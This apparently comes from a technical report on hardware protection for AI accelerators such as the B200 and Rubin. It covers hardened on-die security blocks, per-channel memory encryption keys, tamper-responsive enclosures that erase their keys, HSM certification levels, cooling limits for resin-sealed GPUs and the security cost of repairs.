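A GPU designer could build one hardened block that holds the identity key, runs the start-up checks, signs attestation reports and generates memory keys. At 4 square millimetres, the block would take up 0.25 percent of a B200's silicon. Duplicating a security processor of ten million transistors would add 0.005 percent to the B200's 208 billion transistors. The block could use a shield, dense sensors and masked circuits without slowing the compute units.

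The block would be most useful against theft of an identity key. However, its detectors would not work while the GPU was switched off, so they would not stop a laboratory from dissolving the chip and reading its fuses. To defend against this attack, the designer would need the hidden encryption circuit that Zonenberg and colleagues recommend. The SLC22 similarly encrypts all its stored data and mixes its circuits together.

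Protecting the memory keys is harder because they have to leave the block. The encryption engines sit beside the memory controllers, spread around the die, and each needs a key. On Rubin, masked versions of these engines would cover an estimated 5 to 35 square millimetres. The designer would have to harden that area and the wires that deliver the keys, or accept that the engines are easier to attack than the block.

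Using many keys would limit the damage if an attacker extracted one. Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks have 256 channels in total. If each channel had its own key, one extracted key could decrypt about 1.1 GB, or 0.4 percent of the GPU's memory. The block would have to generate the keys independently, because an attacker who found a master key could calculate all the keys derived from it.

A hardened block cannot protect weights after the engines decrypt them. It also does not help if its firmware signs an attestation report for altered software, so the start-up checks need as much protection as the keys.

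A small block would be easier to certify than a whole GPU. A laboratory could test it under the smartcard rules. NVIDIA could reuse the design in several GPUs, though a new manufacturing process would require new physical tests. Buyers would need to check what the certificate covers, because a "High" rating for the block would not apply to the HBM or compute units.

### Modules that erase their keys

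Hardware security modules protect a whole circuit board. In a typical design, the maker wraps the board in a flexible foil with a mesh of very thin conductors and seals it in resin. Drilling through the foil or peeling it off breaks or short-circuits a conductor. A detection circuit senses this, so the module can erase its keys before anyone reaches the chips. A small battery keeps the circuit running when the module is unplugged.

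IBM's 4770 is a module of this kind on a PCIe card. IBM states that the card's sensors immediately destroy all keys and sensitive data if they detect tampering. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the 4770 an overall rating of Level 4, the highest, but under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current US standard, FIPS 140-3. The certificate had a sunset date of September 21, 2026. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes the company's own module as still undergoing Level 4 validation and lists that level's requirements, including an immediate response to tampering and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages.

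Level 4 does not cover every physical attack. NIST's certificate for the 4770 marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. That FIPS 140-2 category includes power analysis, so the certificate gives no assurance about how much the module leaks through its power use.

Erasing keys works well because they are small. On a GPU with plaintext HBM, the enclosure would have to trigger the erasure of 80 GB or more, which would succeed only if the GPU's power, memory controllers and firmware all kept working. Cutting the power alone might not be enough if the attacker had cooled the memory. If the GPU encrypted its HBM, the enclosure would need to erase only the memory keys. HBM encryption and tamper detection are therefore much more useful together than separately.

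### Sealing a GPU or a server

Cooling is the main obstacle to wrapping a GPU in resin. The temperature difference across a layer of resin is

power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

Suppose the resin is 1 millimetre thick and conducts 1 watt per metre per degree, which is typical of resin made for cooling electronics. In a security module that spreads 20 watts over 50 square centimetres, the temperature difference across the resin would be only 4 °C. In a B200 that sent 1,000 watts through the resin over its 16 square centimetres of GPU silicon, the difference would be 625 °C, and the GPU would burn out long before it got that hot.

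The designer would therefore have to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let only pipes and cables through the mesh. Water that warms by 10 °C has to flow at about 1.4 litres a minute to carry away 1,000 watts, which two narrow pipes can handle. The openings would need bends or metal barriers to stop an attacker from inserting a probe. Air cooling would need much larger openings, which are harder to protect.

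The battery is another inconvenience because it has to keep the mesh powered during shipping and storage, and the module loses its keys if it runs out. Vincent Immler and colleagues have developed covers that need no battery. Each cover contains a grid of electrodes whose capacitances differ slightly from those of other covers because of manufacturing variations. At power-on, a circuit underneath measures the capacitances and calculates a key from them. The key does not exist while the power is off, and a hole in the cover changes the capacitances so that the circuit can no longer reproduce it.

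Such a cover could protect the identity key stored in a switched-off GPU's fuses. If the GPU stored that key encrypted under the cover's key, a laboratory that opened the cover and read the fuses would get only ciphertext. It would be difficult to distinguish a small hole from the effects of heat and vibration. A server's temperature changes far more than a bank module's, and a cover that tolerated all normal changes might also fail to detect a very fine probe.

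*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes hardware for verifying how companies use AI chips, also relies on a tamper-protected enclosure. The enclosure holds the accelerator and a separate processor that monitors it and enforces agreed rules. The same enclosure could also protect weights, which would spread the development cost. Governments that wanted to verify an agreement would have their own reasons to test it thoroughly.

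Repair may decide how large an enclosure can be. Suppose that 5 percent of GPUs need a hardware repair each year.

| Sealed unit | GPUs | Average time between repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1 | 20 years |
| Server board | 8 | 2.5 years |
| Rack | 72 | About 100 days |

Failures of cables, pumps and CPUs would shorten these times. A rack-sized enclosure would protect both the GPUs and the links between them, but technicians would have to open it several times a year. A single-GPU enclosure would rarely need opening, and staff could replace the whole unit, though its links would still need encryption.

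Each repair also gives an attacker an opportunity. The repairer has to open the enclosure, replace the part, close it and issue new keys, so a repairer who works for a state could install a probe and seal it in. The owner could forbid repairs and destroy failed units, but a failed 72-GPU rack would be expensive to throw away. With smaller enclosures, the owner could destroy one GPU at a time.
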